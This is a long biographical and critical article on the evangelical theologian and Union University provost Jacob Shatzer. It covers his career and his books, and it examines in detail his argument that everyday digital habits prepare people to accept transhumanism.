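# Jacob Shatzer: theologian, university provost and writer on technology

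## Education, university posts and work with evangelical institutions

Jacob Shatzer is an American theologian who writes on technology, ethics and Christian higher education. Since July 2024 he has been provost, or chief academic officer, of Union University in Jackson, Tennessee. He is an evangelical, part of the branch of Protestantism that stresses the Bible's authority, personal conversion and spreading the faith. His denomination, the Southern Baptist Convention, is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States and runs seminaries and a public policy agency. According to an older Union University staff profile, *Jacob Shatzer*, he is an ordained Southern Baptist minister who has worked in youth ministry and as a supply preacher, filling in for congregations that lack a pastor.

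Readers interested in religious views of artificial intelligence (AI) are likely to encounter Shatzer through his book *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2019). Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. The image of God is the biblical teaching that God made human beings to resemble or represent him, and many Christians base human dignity on it. The research team at the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptists' policy agency, still recommends the book to pastors. It is one of three works suggested for further reading in *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's guide to AI for churches. Shatzer's book is the oldest of the three and the only one without AI in its title.

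### Degrees and posts

Shatzer earned a bachelor's degree in biblical studies and languages at Union in 2007. Ellsworth (2024), in *Shatzer named Union University provost*, quotes David Dockery, a former president of Union, who remembered meeting Shatzer as an incoming freshman. Shatzer then took a Master of Divinity, the usual degree for Protestant clergy, at Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, Kentucky. He completed his doctorate in 2014 at Marquette University, a Jesuit Catholic university in Milwaukee. His current staff profile, *Jacob Shatzer* (Union University), lists the field as religious studies with an emphasis on theological ethics. He taught at two Christian institutions, Sterling College in Kansas and Palm Beach Atlantic University in Florida, before returning to Union in 2017.

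Union's Baptist character goes back to its origins. Tennessee Baptists still had three regional conventions in 1873, when committees from all three met and called for a first-class regional university, according to the university's *An Overview of the University*. Union's immediate predecessor came out of this joint campaign.

Shatzer returned to the School of Theology and Missions as assistant professor and associate dean. He described the job to the student newspaper, *Cardinal & Cream*, as "half teaching half administration", and the share of administration grew from then on. He became associate professor in 2019 and assistant provost in 2020. The trustees gave him tenure in April 2021, according to Union University's *Union trustees approve tenure and faculty promotions* (2021). The university's page of his recorded talks, *Jacob Shatzer*, lists him in March 2022 as associate dean, assistant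 provost, director for curriculum and program development, and associate professor.

By January 2023 he was associate provost and dean of instruction, leading university-wide work on the curriculum and faculty development, according to a speaker's biography from the Center for Faith and Culture, *Jacob Shatzer*. In April 2024 Union announced that he would succeed John Netland as provost on 1 July. Netland had been provost since 2017 and wanted to return to teaching English. Shatzer told the student newspaper that he looked forward to working out a vision for Union's academic programmes over the next five to ten years.

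Union University's *Personnel*, its staff list for 2026–27, lists the deans of nine colleges and schools under the provost, including pharmacy, nursing and business, along with the library and the registrar. One of the nine is the dean of Theology and Missions, the school where Shatzer had started as associate dean.

Union University's trustees promoted Shatzer to full professor in April 2025, while he was provost (Ellsworth, 2025, *Union trustees adopt institutional statement on biblical anthropology, approve budget*). The staff list for 2026–27 still has "Associate Professor", evidently an oversight, since his current profile gives the higher rank. He remains provost, and in the spring 2026 issue of the university magazine, *Unionite*, he comments in that role on the arrival of a new dean of arts and sciences.

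At the meeting where he was promoted, Union's trustees also adopted a ten-part statement on theological anthropology, the part of theology that asks what a human being is. They affirmed, among other things, that human beings bear God's image, that they are both physical and spiritual, that God made them male and female, and that he made them as individuals for community. The statement is meant to give professors in every field a common account of human nature to work from. In its introduction, *A Framework for Biblical Anthropology* criticizes "much confusion" in the surrounding culture about human identity. A commentator in The Christian Post discussed the statement in a piece on Pope Leo XIV, AI and the question of what a human being is.

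Ellsworth credits the framework to a group of professors but names none of them, so it would be a guess to call it Shatzer's work. Shatzer had, however, already published on the question it addresses, and as provost he now leads a faculty with an official answer to it. In April 2026 the trustees authorised a degree in data science that will also cover the ethics of AI, data privacy and digital surveillance, as Ellsworth (2026) notes in *Union trustees reaffirm Christ-centered excellence with new chapel and faculty promotions*. The spokesman for that programme was Brian Glas, who chairs computer science, so it too is poor evidence of Shatzer's own influence.

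### Seminaries, the policy agency and other evangelical bodies

Most of Shatzer's work outside Union has been for evangelical institutions, several of which belong to the Southern Baptist Convention. He teaches part-time for two of the convention's seminaries, the graduate schools that train its clergy. Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary's *Jacob W. Shatzer* lists him as an affiliate professor of Christian ethics. At Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, where he earned his divinity degree, he is an adjunct professor for doctoral courses in ethics. The doctoral teaching may matter more than its size suggests, because doctoral students often go on to teach ethics themselves.

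Shatzer also worked with a third seminary, Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary in North Carolina. Its L. Russ Bush Center for Faith and Culture, which relates Christian belief to public and cultural questions, engaged him to respond to all of the presenters at a two-day conference on personhood in February 2024. The topics were mental health, identity, technology, life and civic engagement.

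His connection with the ERLC is less clear. In 2019 he gave a paper, "Discontents and Dangers: Theological Critique in an Age of Democracy, Inc.," for the agency's scholarly arm, its Research Institute. That April the institute produced *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, twelve articles, each with affirmations and denials. The signers affirmed that the development of AI shows human creativity. They denied that anyone should assign human worth or moral agency to a machine, or that AI would ever attain the same dignity as people.

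Strode (2019) reports in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* that nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed the statement. Strode names nineteen of them, including Union's president, Samuel Oliver, and Dockery, then president of Trinity Evangelical Divinity School. Shatzer is not among the nineteen, but because the list is partial, it does not show whether he signed.

The ERLC's later thinking is closer to Shatzer's. When the agency released the statement, its project leader, Jason Thacker, stressed that scripture nowhere condemns a tool as evil in itself and that the fault lies with sinful human beings. The signers had already denied that the use of AI is morally neutral, and that idea became central to *The Work of Our Hands*. The ERLC research team writes there that people are "discipled by our tools", and it returns to the point in its advice on sermons, schoolwork and chatbots. Shatzer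 had argued in 2019 that everyday technology trains its users to want certain things. The guide includes his book in its reading list, which shows that the agency regards the book as compatible with its own position. The listing is only slight evidence that the ERLC took the idea from him, since other Christian writers on technology hold it too.

Outside the denomination, Shatzer has been a consultant to BibleMesh, which offers online courses in the Bible and theology, and wrote a short piece on transhumanism for it in 2019. He also has two essays from 2020 on the website of the International Alliance for Christian Education (IACE), an association of Christian schools, colleges and related organisations. One is about how students can avoid "consuming—or being consumed by—college". Between 2012 and 2019 he read papers at nine annual meeting sessions of the Evangelical Theological Society,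 a professional body for evangelical scholars. Several dealt with technology, an interest he also pursued at the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity and as an assistant editor of the journal *Ethics & Medicine*. A 2018 paper was about the purpose of theology courses in Christian universities, and he wrote a book on a closely related question.

### *Faithful Learning* and *Biblical Ethics*

Shatzer has written four books: *A Spreading and Abiding Hope* (2015), *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2019), *Faithful Learning* (2023) and *Biblical Ethics* (2024). He also edited a volume of essays by the theologian A. J. Conyers in 2014. The list of books in his Union University profile omits *Transhumanism and the Image of God* and *Faithful Learning*, but includes other books on which he worked as an editor or contributor. Among these are two study Bibles and four volumes of essays from Union's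 own press, under the title *Religio et Eruditio*.

*Faithful Learning* (Shatzer, 2023) is a theology primer for professors at Christian universities, who may have a doctorate in a subject such as chemistry but no training in theology. It starts from a premise that Union asks all its staff to share. In *Our Core Values*, the university calls on them to "integrate Christian faith in all learning and doing", on the supposition that what God reveals in scripture cannot contradict what he reveals through creation. On that view, chemists and historians cannot leave doctrine to the theologians. The publisher suggests that directors of faculty development buy the book in bulk, and Shatzer was himself in charge of faculty development at Union when it came out.

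The book's twelve chapters follow the usual order of a doctrine textbook, from God and creation through humanity, sin, and the person and work of Christ to the last things (death, judgment, heaven and hell). In each chapter, Shatzer explains the doctrine in plain terms. A scholar from another subject then writes a few pages on how the doctrine informs that subject, where it challenges the subject's assumptions, and what theologians can learn from the subject. Each chapter ends with Bible passages and a short reading list.

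Shatzer's treatment of creation shows most clearly how he thinks a doctrine should inform an academic discipline. He holds that "the world God created exceeds the world scientists can measure". On this view, Christians have a reason to do science because there is an ordered creation to study, but a scientist who concludes that only measurable things exist has gone beyond what the measurements can show. In the chapter on humanity, Shatzer asks readers to treat shared humanity as fundamental before they add the adjectives that divide people. He argues that human beings kept the image of God after the fall, and that they are embodied souls who will also be embodied in eternity. A psychologist or a nurse who accepts this has a reason to distrust any account that treats the body as a mere container for the mind. The same doctrine also bears on the debate over transhumanism.

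The two available reviews of *Faithful Learning* agree about its theology but disagree about the contributors' sections. One, in *Christian Scholar's Review* (2023), is by a professor at Houston Christian University, where the provost had bought a copy for every professor, as the publisher hoped provosts would. The reviewer praises Shatzer for keeping to what Christians hold in common and for giving academics "a grammar of essential theology", but thinks the contributors' sections "feel tacked on at best". Shatzer never refers to them in his chapters, and the theologians he does quote don't discuss the classroom. Christina Gonet, reviewing the book for IACE, counts the same sections among its greatest contributions because they give professors examples to imitate.

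The disagreement bears on the thesis itself, because a clear summary of the doctrine of sin does not show that the doctrine makes any difference to sociology. Only the contributors can show that, and they succeed unevenly. Matt Henderson, a sociologist at Union, comes nearest, because he shows the doctrine changing what a researcher looks for. He argues that belief in original sin should lead a scholar to study how greed and fear corrupt institutions as well as individuals, while staying wary of the utopian hopes of earlier social reformers. Jeannette Russ, an engineer at Union, points out that missionaries who bring clean water or solar lighting may gain a hearing in places otherwise closed to them. That is a Christian use of engineering, but the engineering would be the same if an atheist did it. Blake McKinney, a historian, objects that most of his colleagues have replaced divine providence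 with impersonal causes such as class and race. His claim is the most far-reaching of the three, but a historian who accepted it would still need a way to tell from the evidence where providence had acted.

*Faithful Learning* makes a good case that professors at Christian universities should know some doctrine, and a weaker case that doctrine affects the content of every subject. Gonet is probably right to treat it as a beginning. She suggests that professors read it together and work out the links for themselves, perhaps with a theologian's help. She also notices that the chapter on God describes one essence in three persons but defines only "essence", and that Shatzer doesn't define "person" until four chapters later. The definition matters for his other work because the central question of his 2021 article about AI is what makes something a person.

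Ellsworth reports that the *Southwestern Journal of Theology* named the book the best in Christian education for 2023. The journal belongs to the seminary where Shatzer is an affiliate professor, so the award is better evidence of his standing among Southern Baptists than of the book's reception elsewhere. Mittwede (2025) later reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Christianity & Education*.

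*Biblical Ethics* is shorter and more conventional. B&H Academic, which had also published *Faithful Learning*, released it in July 2024 with the subtitle *A Short Companion*. Union had announced it that April with a different subtitle, *Scripture's One Voice and Vision for Life*. Shatzer alone wrote the text; C. Ben Mitchell and Jason Thacker, who are also named on the publisher's page, edit the series and wrote its preface. He argues that the Bible's moral teaching is unified, despite the variety of its books. He reads the Bible as one story in which God's successive covenants, or binding promises between God and a people, lead towards redemption. He discusses the Old and New Testaments in turn, then tries to draw an ethic from the whole. He also considers challenges to the project and how a church might put such an ethic into practice.

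## How Shatzer came to write about technology

*Transhumanism and the Image of God* combines two subjects that Shatzer began studying separately as a doctoral student at Marquette: how ordinary technology changes what people want, and the political thought of the Baptist theologian A. J. Conyers. He told Cardinal & Cream in 2019 that he felt a responsibility to use his learning in a way that "serves the church", which explains why he writes for Christians but not why he chose to write about technology.

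Shatzer's writing on technology began with a paper for a conference in July 2011, the eighteenth annual meeting of the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, a Christian bioethics centre in Illinois. The meeting was about reclaiming Christian influence in technology, science and medicine, and Shatzer's paper was on virtual reality and robots. He could not attend, so Hans Madueme read it for him. *Ethics & Medicine* published a revised version in its summer 2012 issue as "Are We Forming Ourselves for a Posthuman Future?"

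The peer-reviewed journal works in association with the Center and defends a Hippocratic view of medicine from a Jewish and Christian standpoint, so Shatzer was writing for readers who shared his religious premises and many of his worries about biotechnology. He already worked at the journal as an editorial assistant, and its editor, C. Ben Mitchell, was based at Union.

Shatzer uses "posthuman" to mean a next stage of human evolution, reached through technology. The article's example is uploading, the idea that a person's consciousness could move onto a hard drive and live on there. Shatzer observed that few people would volunteer for this, but he doubted that their reluctance would last and suspected that much less alarming technologies might wear it down.

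### Smith's secular liturgies

To explain how that could happen, Shatzer turned to the philosopher James K. A. Smith, whose book *Desiring the Kingdom* appeared in 2009. Smith holds that human beings are lovers before they are thinkers, a view that goes back at least to Augustine. People relate to the world mainly by desiring things in it, and their desire always aims at some picture of the good life, often without their noticing. Habits incline them towards that picture. They acquire these habits through bodily routines and rituals, which work on the imagination more than on the intellect. On this account, someone who rejects consumerism in principle could still come to want what a consumer wants by going to the mall regularly.

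Smith divides habits into thin and thick. A thin habit, such as flossing, seems to have nothing to do with what a person loves. A thick habit carries meaning and shapes the person's identity. But Smith thinks no habit is neutral, because even a thin one can serve a thick end. Shatzer gives the example of exercise, which one person might do to have more years with the family and another to become attractive enough to leave a spouse and start again.

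Smith uses "liturgy", the usual word for the set order of a church service, to mean any routine that trains people in what to love above all else. His examples of secular liturgies are the shopping mall, patriotic displays at sporting events, and the university, which he thinks forms students' desires more than it informs their minds. Each implies a view of what is wrong with human life, what a flourishing life would be, and how to get there.

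Shatzer turned these ideas into a two-stage test. He first asks what a practice implies about the human problem, flourishing and success. Then he asks whether taking part in it makes people more willing to accept a posthuman future. An ordinary ethical question, such as whether it is wrong to kill an avatar (the figure that represents a user on screen), would address neither issue.

### Second Life and the care robot

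Shatzer's first case was Second Life, a virtual world run by Linden Lab. Unlike a competitive game, it has no set objective, and it continues to exist when a user logs out. Users build things, meet each other and trade in a currency they can exchange for US dollars. Shatzer reported just over 2.4 million sign-ups by the end of June 2011 and almost 600,000 users online in a week in late 2010. About 34,000 had active "homes" there. Transactions between users totaled $160 million in the first quarter of 2010. He admitted that the excitement of a few years earlier had faded and that Linden Lab had cut staff, but thought that virtual worlds deserved study whatever happened to Second Life.

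In Shatzer's reading, Second Life presents the human problem as a lack of good relationships and possessions. People feel that their looks misrepresent them, live too far from others who share their interests, or can't afford the house or car they want. Flourishing means being free of those limits, and a user succeeds by expressing an authentic self on a screen, among like-minded people and beautiful things.

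At the second stage, he argued, users grow less committed to life in a body. They learn to enjoy a digital sunset and get used to a place where success is much easier to control than among real bodies and obligations. He gave control only a sentence or so here, but it became a main theme of his later book.

The second case was the humanoid robot that looks after old or chronically ill people. Shatzer left aside surgical robots because they extend what a surgeon does, whereas a humanoid carer replaces a person. He accepted that robots could usefully remind patients to take medicine, monitor heart rate, connect patients to staff by video, and cook and clean. But he objected to how their promoters set up the choice, because comparing robots only with nursing homes or care that nobody can afford settles the question in advance.

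The human problem in this case is failing bodies, loneliness and lack of money. For society as a whole, Shatzer added, the problem seems to be too many ill and old people. Flourishing means that the old receive care and keep their independence, which he called a noble goal. It also means that everyone else avoids the sacrifice of caring for them in person or paying someone to do it. Success means providing care with as little money and feeling as possible.

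He then named three groups who might become more accepting of a posthuman future because of the robots. Old people may grow fond of the machines, nurses and doctors may get used to working alongside them, and relatives who choose a robot once may find it easier to choose one again.

### How far the evidence goes

Shatzer called for careful use of virtual worlds and care robots, not a ban. He asked Christian communities to keep up "counter-practices", habits that resist the pull of the technology. He said that neither the Bible nor Christian tradition clearly rules out either technology, and he denied that humanoid robots lead inevitably to a posthuman future. He rejected a slippery-slope argument by name. He still argued that each use makes the next step easier to accept, but in his view people can stop. How much weight his warning deserves depends on how strong the pull is, which is a question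 of fact.

The article offers little evidence to answer it. The Second Life figures show that the site was busy, but Smith's theory is about repetition, and a weekly total does not show how often any one person visited or how that person changed. For robots, Shatzer relied on the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who had described people becoming absorbed in what felt like a relationship with Paro, a robot baby seal made for the ill, the elderly and the troubled. Paro may show that people grow attached to machines, but it is weak evidence about a humanoid nurse and even weaker evidence about anyone's wish to leave the body behind. Shatzer saw part of the problem and asked for longer studies, including some on whether people stay attached to their robot seals over many years.

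Surveys of players offer more direct evidence. The religion scholar Robert Geraci asked users of Second Life about uploading their minds, and 20 per cent said they would consider Second Life an attractive alternative to earthly life if their minds could move there. Engadget singled this out as the most startling result. *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination* (2012), by Geraci, cites a similar figure from the economist Edward Castronova: 22 per cent of people who played the online game EverQuest would live in its world if they could. These minorities are large enough to make Shatzer's suspicion reasonable, but they don't show that playing produced the wish. People who are unhappy with ordinary life may be more likely to sign up, and neither figure comes with a comparison group of people who don't play.

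Geraci's own small survey of transhumanists, sent to two of their e-mail lists, found that 51 per cent liked the idea of uploading themselves into such a game. That suggests an influence in the opposite direction, in which people who already hope for a posthuman future take up virtual worlds because they fit that hope. Stories may matter as well. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that those who watched more science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading. This too is only a correlation, but a film about uploading presents the idea to viewers directly, whereas Shatzer's argument requires a routine to give people the idea without anyone mentioning it.

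The theory also has an internal difficulty, because if two people can do the same exercises for opposite ends, an observer can't tell from the activity which end each person is pursuing. A disabled user, for example, might value Second Life for company that their body makes hard to find, and might come away wanting more company offline. Shatzer interviewed no users, so his account of what the practice implies is one plausible interpretation among several.

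These doubts weaken his criticism of care robots less, because much of it does not depend on the posthuman future. If a family buys a grandmother a robot so that nobody has to visit her, one can object on her behalf whether or not her grandchildren ever consider uploading their minds.

### The articles of 2013 and 2015

Shatzer's *Virtue, Vice, and Virtual Worlds* (2012), a 34-page article on moral formation, opened the first issue of the *Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture*. In *A Posthuman Liturgy?* (2013), an article for *The New Bioethics*, he returned to virtual reality and care robots and again used Smith's idea of liturgy. He later reused parts of that article in the first chapter of *Transhumanism and the Image of God*.

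By 2015 he was making the argument about technology in general. In a guest editorial for *Ethics & Medicine* he discussed the "technological imperative", the idea that technology develops as if it had a will of its own and people cannot hold it back. Shatzer argued instead that people may well be able to refuse a technology, but that the technologies they already use have formed their wills so thoroughly that "we do not really want to do so". They come to see the world as a set of technical problems that need technical fixes. He recommended older virtues that the writer Wendell Berry praised, such as humility, thrift and neighbourliness. He also said that people should surely reject some developments in biotechnology, but he did not name any.

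The editorial makes the theory more ambitious and harder to test. A patient's refusal of a treatment shows a will still free of technology's influence, while acceptance may show that the influence has worked or only that the treatment is good, and Shatzer gave no way to tell which.

The same issue carried his longer article "Theology and Technology: Mapping the Questions", which compares ten thinkers, nine broadly Christian and one Jewish. He found that a writer's attitude to technology depends largely on the writer's discipline. Those who want theology and science to be in harmony tend to treat technology as a set of tools that people can direct well or badly. Those who begin from doctrine or philosophy are more inclined to agree with the French thinker Jacques Ellul that technology brings ends of its own. Shatzer sympathised with this second group, which he placed towards the "alarmist"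 end of the range.

Shatzer's most interesting observation was that James Peterson, the most enthusiastic of the ten authors about altering human genes, plays down what genes can do, while several of the critics describe the power of technology in dazzling terms. Both have a motive, since the enthusiast wants to calm fears and the critic wants to raise them. The evidence only suggests a pattern, because it comes from ten Western academics whom Shatzer chose himself. But it is fair to watch for exaggeration in his own work, since he too has a reason to think technology is powerful.

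### A. J. Conyers and political theology

While he was writing about robots and avatars, Shatzer was preparing a dissertation in political theology, the study of how beliefs about God bear on government and society. Marquette University's *Completed doctoral dissertations* (2026) lists it under 2013 as "'A Spreading and Abiding Hope': A.J. Conyers and Evangelical Theopolitical Imagination", with a director named Long.

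This interest led to two books. In 2014 Shatzer edited a collection of Conyers's essays, *Safeguarding a Truly Catholic Vision of the World*. The next year he published *A Spreading and Abiding Hope*, with a foreword by the theologian D. Stephen Long. It almost certainly grew out of Shatzer's dissertation, because the two share a main title and subject, and Long is evidently the dissertation director in Marquette's list.

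According to the publisher's description of *A Spreading and Abiding Hope*, Shatzer presents Conyers as a surprising voice among evangelicals who can teach them about the nation-state, free-market capitalism and toleration. One chapter is on "the myth of 'toleration'" and the next is on the return of vocation. Mitchell, by then Union's provost as well as editor of *Ethics & Medicine*, endorsed the book.

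The ideas from Conyers that Shatzer applies to technology come from *The Listening Heart* (2006). Conyers argues that modern societies have lost the sense of vocation, the belief that God calls people and that they will answer to him for their response. In *Transhumanism and the Image of God*, Shatzer explains what such a call involves. It requires a caller, so freedom lies in responding rather than in following one's own impulses. People are often called to something unwelcome, and the call usually brings hardship. The greatest danger for someone who has been called is losing sight of the call.

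Conyers understands attention as the right response to a call. Attentive people do more than concentrate. They order their lives around whatever God has given them to care for. Distraction is the failure to do this, usually by pursuing something connected with the task but less important. In Conyers's example, an attentive furniture maker aims at excellence and beauty, while a distracted one may concentrate just as hard but works mainly for profit and the power that money brings. There is nothing wrong with selling the furniture, as long as profit does not become the main aim.

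Conyers thinks modern people want control when they no longer listen for a call. They seek knowledge to master things rather than to take their proper place among them. He thinks this destroys community, because when one will has complete control, there is nothing left to discuss.

Shatzer points out that *The Listening Heart* does not discuss technology, so he made the connection himself. He had already taken from Smith an account of how a routine can train desire. But a routine can train almost any desire, so in 2012 Shatzer had to work out separately what each technology taught people to want. Conyers gave him one desire to look for, the love of control, and the idea of a "liturgy of control" that he developed in 2019.

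Conyers also left Shatzer with a problem, because if modern people wanted mastery long before they had smartphones, having stopped believing that anyone was calling them, then their devices may express that desire without having created it. Shatzer partly admits this when he describes the desires as new and more accessible forms of common human temptations. He then needs to show that digital technology strengthens an old temptation, which is a more modest and believable claim than that it forms the desire.

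## The argument of "Transhumanism and the Image of God"

Shatzer opens *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (IVP Academic, April 2019) with the "Jetsons fallacy", an idea he found in the work of the historian Michael Bess. The family in the cartoon series *The Jetsons* has a flying car and a robot that cleans, but the people of this future are otherwise just like the people who watched the show. In a 2021 interview for Christian Scholar's Review, Shatzer explained to the computer scientist Derek Schuurman that the fallacy is to assume such machines won't change their users very much.

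His counterexample is the clock. People once told the hour by the sun and the day by the religious calendar. More exact clocks helped them coordinate, but Shatzer argues that clocks also changed how people experienced time and became connected with power and trade. Andrew Sloane, an Australian Baptist theologian who reviewed the book in 2022, thought this was an effective way to begin because clocks are so common.

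### What Shatzer means by transhumanism

Shatzer describes transhumanism as the thinking and method for reaching a posthuman future: "Transhumanism is the process, posthumanism the goal." He reduces it to optimism that technology can radically alter human nature and the belief that individuals have a fundamental right to use it for that purpose. His main source is the Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group of advocates first wrote in 1998. The declaration also calls for solidarity and for responsibility towards future generations. But according to a review by Eric Gossett, a mathematician at Bethel University, Shatzer thinks its closing statement on personal choice shows that individual choice comes first.

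Sloane calls this use of the terms idiosyncratic, and the complaint has substance. According to *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian association for Christianity and science, the biologist Julian Huxley used "transhumanism" in 1950 to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A person might want a longer life and a better memory without wanting to stop being human, and Shatzer's definition attributes to that person a goal they may reject. His definition is closer to the view of the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who describes human nature as "just one point along an evolutionary pathway". Shatzer's warnings of a "transhuman future" could therefore refer to longer lives or to the end of the species, and the reader has to work out which he means each time.

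### From everyday habits to transhumanism

The book's central argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: People learn what to love mainly through their habits.
- Premise 2: Digital tools carry a logic of their own, and they shape their users more than older tools did.
- Premise 3: That logic presents control as a good in itself.
- Premise 4: Transhumanists want the same control, extended to the body and the mind.
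- Conclusion: Ordinary use of digital tools can prepare people to accept transhumanism.

Shatzer takes the claim about habits from Smith and adds support from the technology business. Nir Eyal, who wrote a guide to building habit-forming products, observes that companies' value increasingly depends on the strength of the habits they create. Designers try to create habits, and they often succeed. But a habit does not necessarily change what a person loves, since someone can check e-mail sixty times a day and hate it.

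Shatzer argues that tools have a logic of their own, partly because makers build their own projects into what they make. Joseph Kimmel, a doctoral candidate at Harvard who reviewed the book in 2020, objects that a smartphone need not communicate a "transhuman agenda". Kimmel is right if the logic comes from the makers' purposes, because most of them wanted to sell phones and advertising. Shatzer himself describes social media as a way to collect information for marketers. To connect these commercial purposes to transhumanism, he needs the further claim about control.

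Shatzer argues that digital tools shape people more than a hammer does, first because people have constant access to them. He cites the psychologist Adam Alter, who reported that adults spent 18 minutes a day on their phones in 2008 and two hours and 48 minutes in 2015. A bullied child could once escape by going home, but now the bullies' messages reach the child there too. Constant access is Shatzer's strongest point, although television had already filled many people's evenings.

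His second reason is addiction. Shatzer argues that an alcoholic can give up drink, but a person who can't control their screen use may be unable to give up screens, because many jobs require e-mail. He acknowledges that writers disagree about what such people crave. Some say information, while the critic Alan Jacobs thinks it is other people. If Jacobs is right, the example fits the argument badly, because a longing for company is neither a love of control nor a wish to leave the body behind.

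Finally, Shatzer says that technology is very good at making "technological people", who give up human ends for technical ones and look for a new product whenever an old one causes trouble. But this change in people is the supposed effect of constant access and addiction, so it isn't separate evidence of their power.

Shatzer knows that the research is young. He quotes the cyberpsychologist Mary Aiken, who estimated that studies following children over time would take another ten or twenty years, and he answers that people cannot simply wait for them. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true. Aiken also holds that technology amplifies tendencies people already have, which supports the modest version of Shatzer's thesis, that devices strengthen an old temptation.

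### The liturgy of control

Shatzer calls a use of technology a "liturgy of control" when it trains people to treat control as a good in itself. He describes a self-reinforcing cycle. People think that being human means being in control, so devices that give them a feeling of control seem to make them more human, and they want more of them. He finds the same attitude in the debate over human enhancement, where the philosopher Michael Hauskeller observes that a "better" human being usually turns out to be one with more control over feelings, memories and the time of death.

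Andy Crouch, who reviewed the book for Christianity Today, considered this Shatzer's most helpful contribution because it applies to Christians who would never get a chip implant. It also distinguishes the book from a general complaint about screens.

It is hard to reconcile with the point about addiction, because someone who can't stop scrolling is not in control. Shatzer borrows an answer from the journalist Tony Reinke, who says that people scrolling through their feeds feel in charge while an industry manipulates them. That may describe many users, but plenty of others know they can't stop, and they seem to be learning the opposite lesson.

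Kimmel also worries that talk of "liturgies of control" casts suspicion on cases few Christians would object to, such as an implant that relieves a patient's suffering and also gives the patient control over the body. Shatzer could reply from his reading of Genesis, where God tells human beings to fill, subdue and rule the earth. He takes this to mean ruling as God's representatives. On that view, control is acceptable when it serves God and other people, and wrong when the person exercising it is accountable to nobody. But then the amount of control a device gives its user is a poor guide to whether the device is harmful.

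The step to transhumanism is the weakest in the argument. Many of the examples Gossett collects from the book are similarities between a present habit and a future technology. People who get used to a voice assistant may come to prefer convenience to dealing with other people, and so may welcome a robot. People who design a self in a virtual world may become more open to redesigning their actual selves. These things may happen, but a similarity doesn't show that one leads to the other, and the surveys of virtual-world users don't establish the direction of influence. Shatzer states the conclusion cautiously at the end of his first chapter, asking whether technology might at least make people more interested in transhumanism.

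### A phone in the room

As part of the book's evidence, Shatzer describes a UK study of 142 people, half of whom had a conversation with a smartphone in the room and half without one. He reports that the phone's presence correlated with a loss of empathy and trust, even though nobody was using it. His source is a newspaper article by the technology writer Nicholas Carr.

The original is evidently *Can you connect with me now?* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2012), by two psychologists at the University of Essex. It reported two experiments with 142 people in total, 74 in one and 68 in the other. In both, pairs of strangers talked for ten minutes near a desk with either a plain mobile phone or a notebook on it, outside their direct line of sight. In the first experiment, they discussed an interesting event from the past month. People who had talked near the phone felt less close to their partners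 and thought less of the relationship.

The psychologists measured trust and empathy only in the second experiment. Some pairs discussed plastic holiday trees, and others the most meaningful events of their past year. The phone lowered trust and the empathy people felt from their partners in the meaningful conversations, but made no difference in those about trees. The result Shatzer cites therefore comes from an experiment with 68 people, and it held for only about half of them.

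Later attempts to repeat the work have not supported its findings. In *How bad is the mere presence of a phone?*, Linares and Sellier (2021) closely followed the first experiment with 356 people in 136 groups and found no effect on relationship quality. They also mention a meta-analysis of six studies that found no overall support for the effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failed attempt, by Crowley and colleagues in 2018, in its entry on *Can you connect with me now?*.

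A field study by Misra and colleagues found that coffee-shop customers felt less connected when one of them had a device out. But the customers chose whether to take one out, and The Psychologist noted that less engaging companions may have been more likely to reach for a phone.

The larger replication came two years after the book, so Shatzer could not have known about it, but he used the original result to suggest that a conversation must go much worse when someone is handling the phone. That is quite likely true, but it now needs separate evidence. Linares and Sellier wonder whether people have got used to smartphones. Shatzer could reply that getting used to them is what he is warning about, but then this kind of experiment would be the wrong way to detect it.

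### Three steps away from the body

Three chapters examine what transhumanists want, and Shatzer orders them by distance from the human body. He summarised the chapters in January 2019 in *New Year, New You?*, an essay for the evangelical website The Gospel Coalition.

Shatzer begins with morphological freedom, the freedom to change one's body however one likes. He presents the transhumanist Anders Sandberg's argument that people have a right to life and a right to seek happiness, that only they can decide what makes them happy, and that they need freedom both to survive and to pursue happiness. Sandberg concludes that people have a right to modify their bodies. Shatzer rejects the idea that happiness comes from self-creation, since Christians believe it comes from God, but he does not object to freedom as such.

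Readers who don't share that belief have less reason to be persuaded, but Shatzer's second objection doesn't depend on theology. A review on the site Ethics and Culture quotes his remark that people in the West spend money on Botox while others lack mosquito nets. Sloane wishes Shatzer had developed this point further and had discussed market forces in connection with altering the body, not just social media. Shatzer also relies on a distinction between therapy and enhancement. Glasses and a replacement tooth count as permitted therapy, but a vaccine is harder to classify because it gives a healthy person an immunity they didn't have.

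The second step is to merge with machines. Shatzer borrows the artist Laura Beloff's word "hybronaut" for a person who lives in augmented reality, where a device such as smart glasses alters what the wearer perceives. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that tools can deeply restructure human beings. Even using a stick can change how the brain distinguishes near space from far space, and monkeys with chips in their brains have learned to move a robotic arm by thought.

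Shatzer worries most about the "reality filter", which would remove unwanted sights from a person's view as a spam filter removes unwanted e-mail. Someone could use it to avoid seeing the poor. His argument is strongest here, because people already use social media for the same purpose, surrounding themselves with others of their own age, income and opinions. The objection also holds whether or not anyone becomes posthuman, since Christians have a duty to love the neighbours they would be filtering out.

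The last step is mind uploading. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt predicts that software will one day turn a "mindfile" of someone's thoughts and memories into a "mindclone", and thinks that people add to this file whenever they post on social media. Shatzer mentions the common objection, also raised by transhumanists, that the result might be only a copy. His own objection is that God redeemed the body by taking on flesh in Christ, so salvation cannot be an escape from it. Sloane points out that Shatzer missed an opportunity to argue against uploading from how deeply human thinking depends on the body, which he discusses elsewhere in the book. Unbelievers could also have accepted that argument.

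### Counterpractices and the table

In the second half of the book, Shatzer discusses technology that his readers already use. He gives a chapter each to experience, place, relationships and the self, and suggests counterpractices of the kind he called for in 2012.

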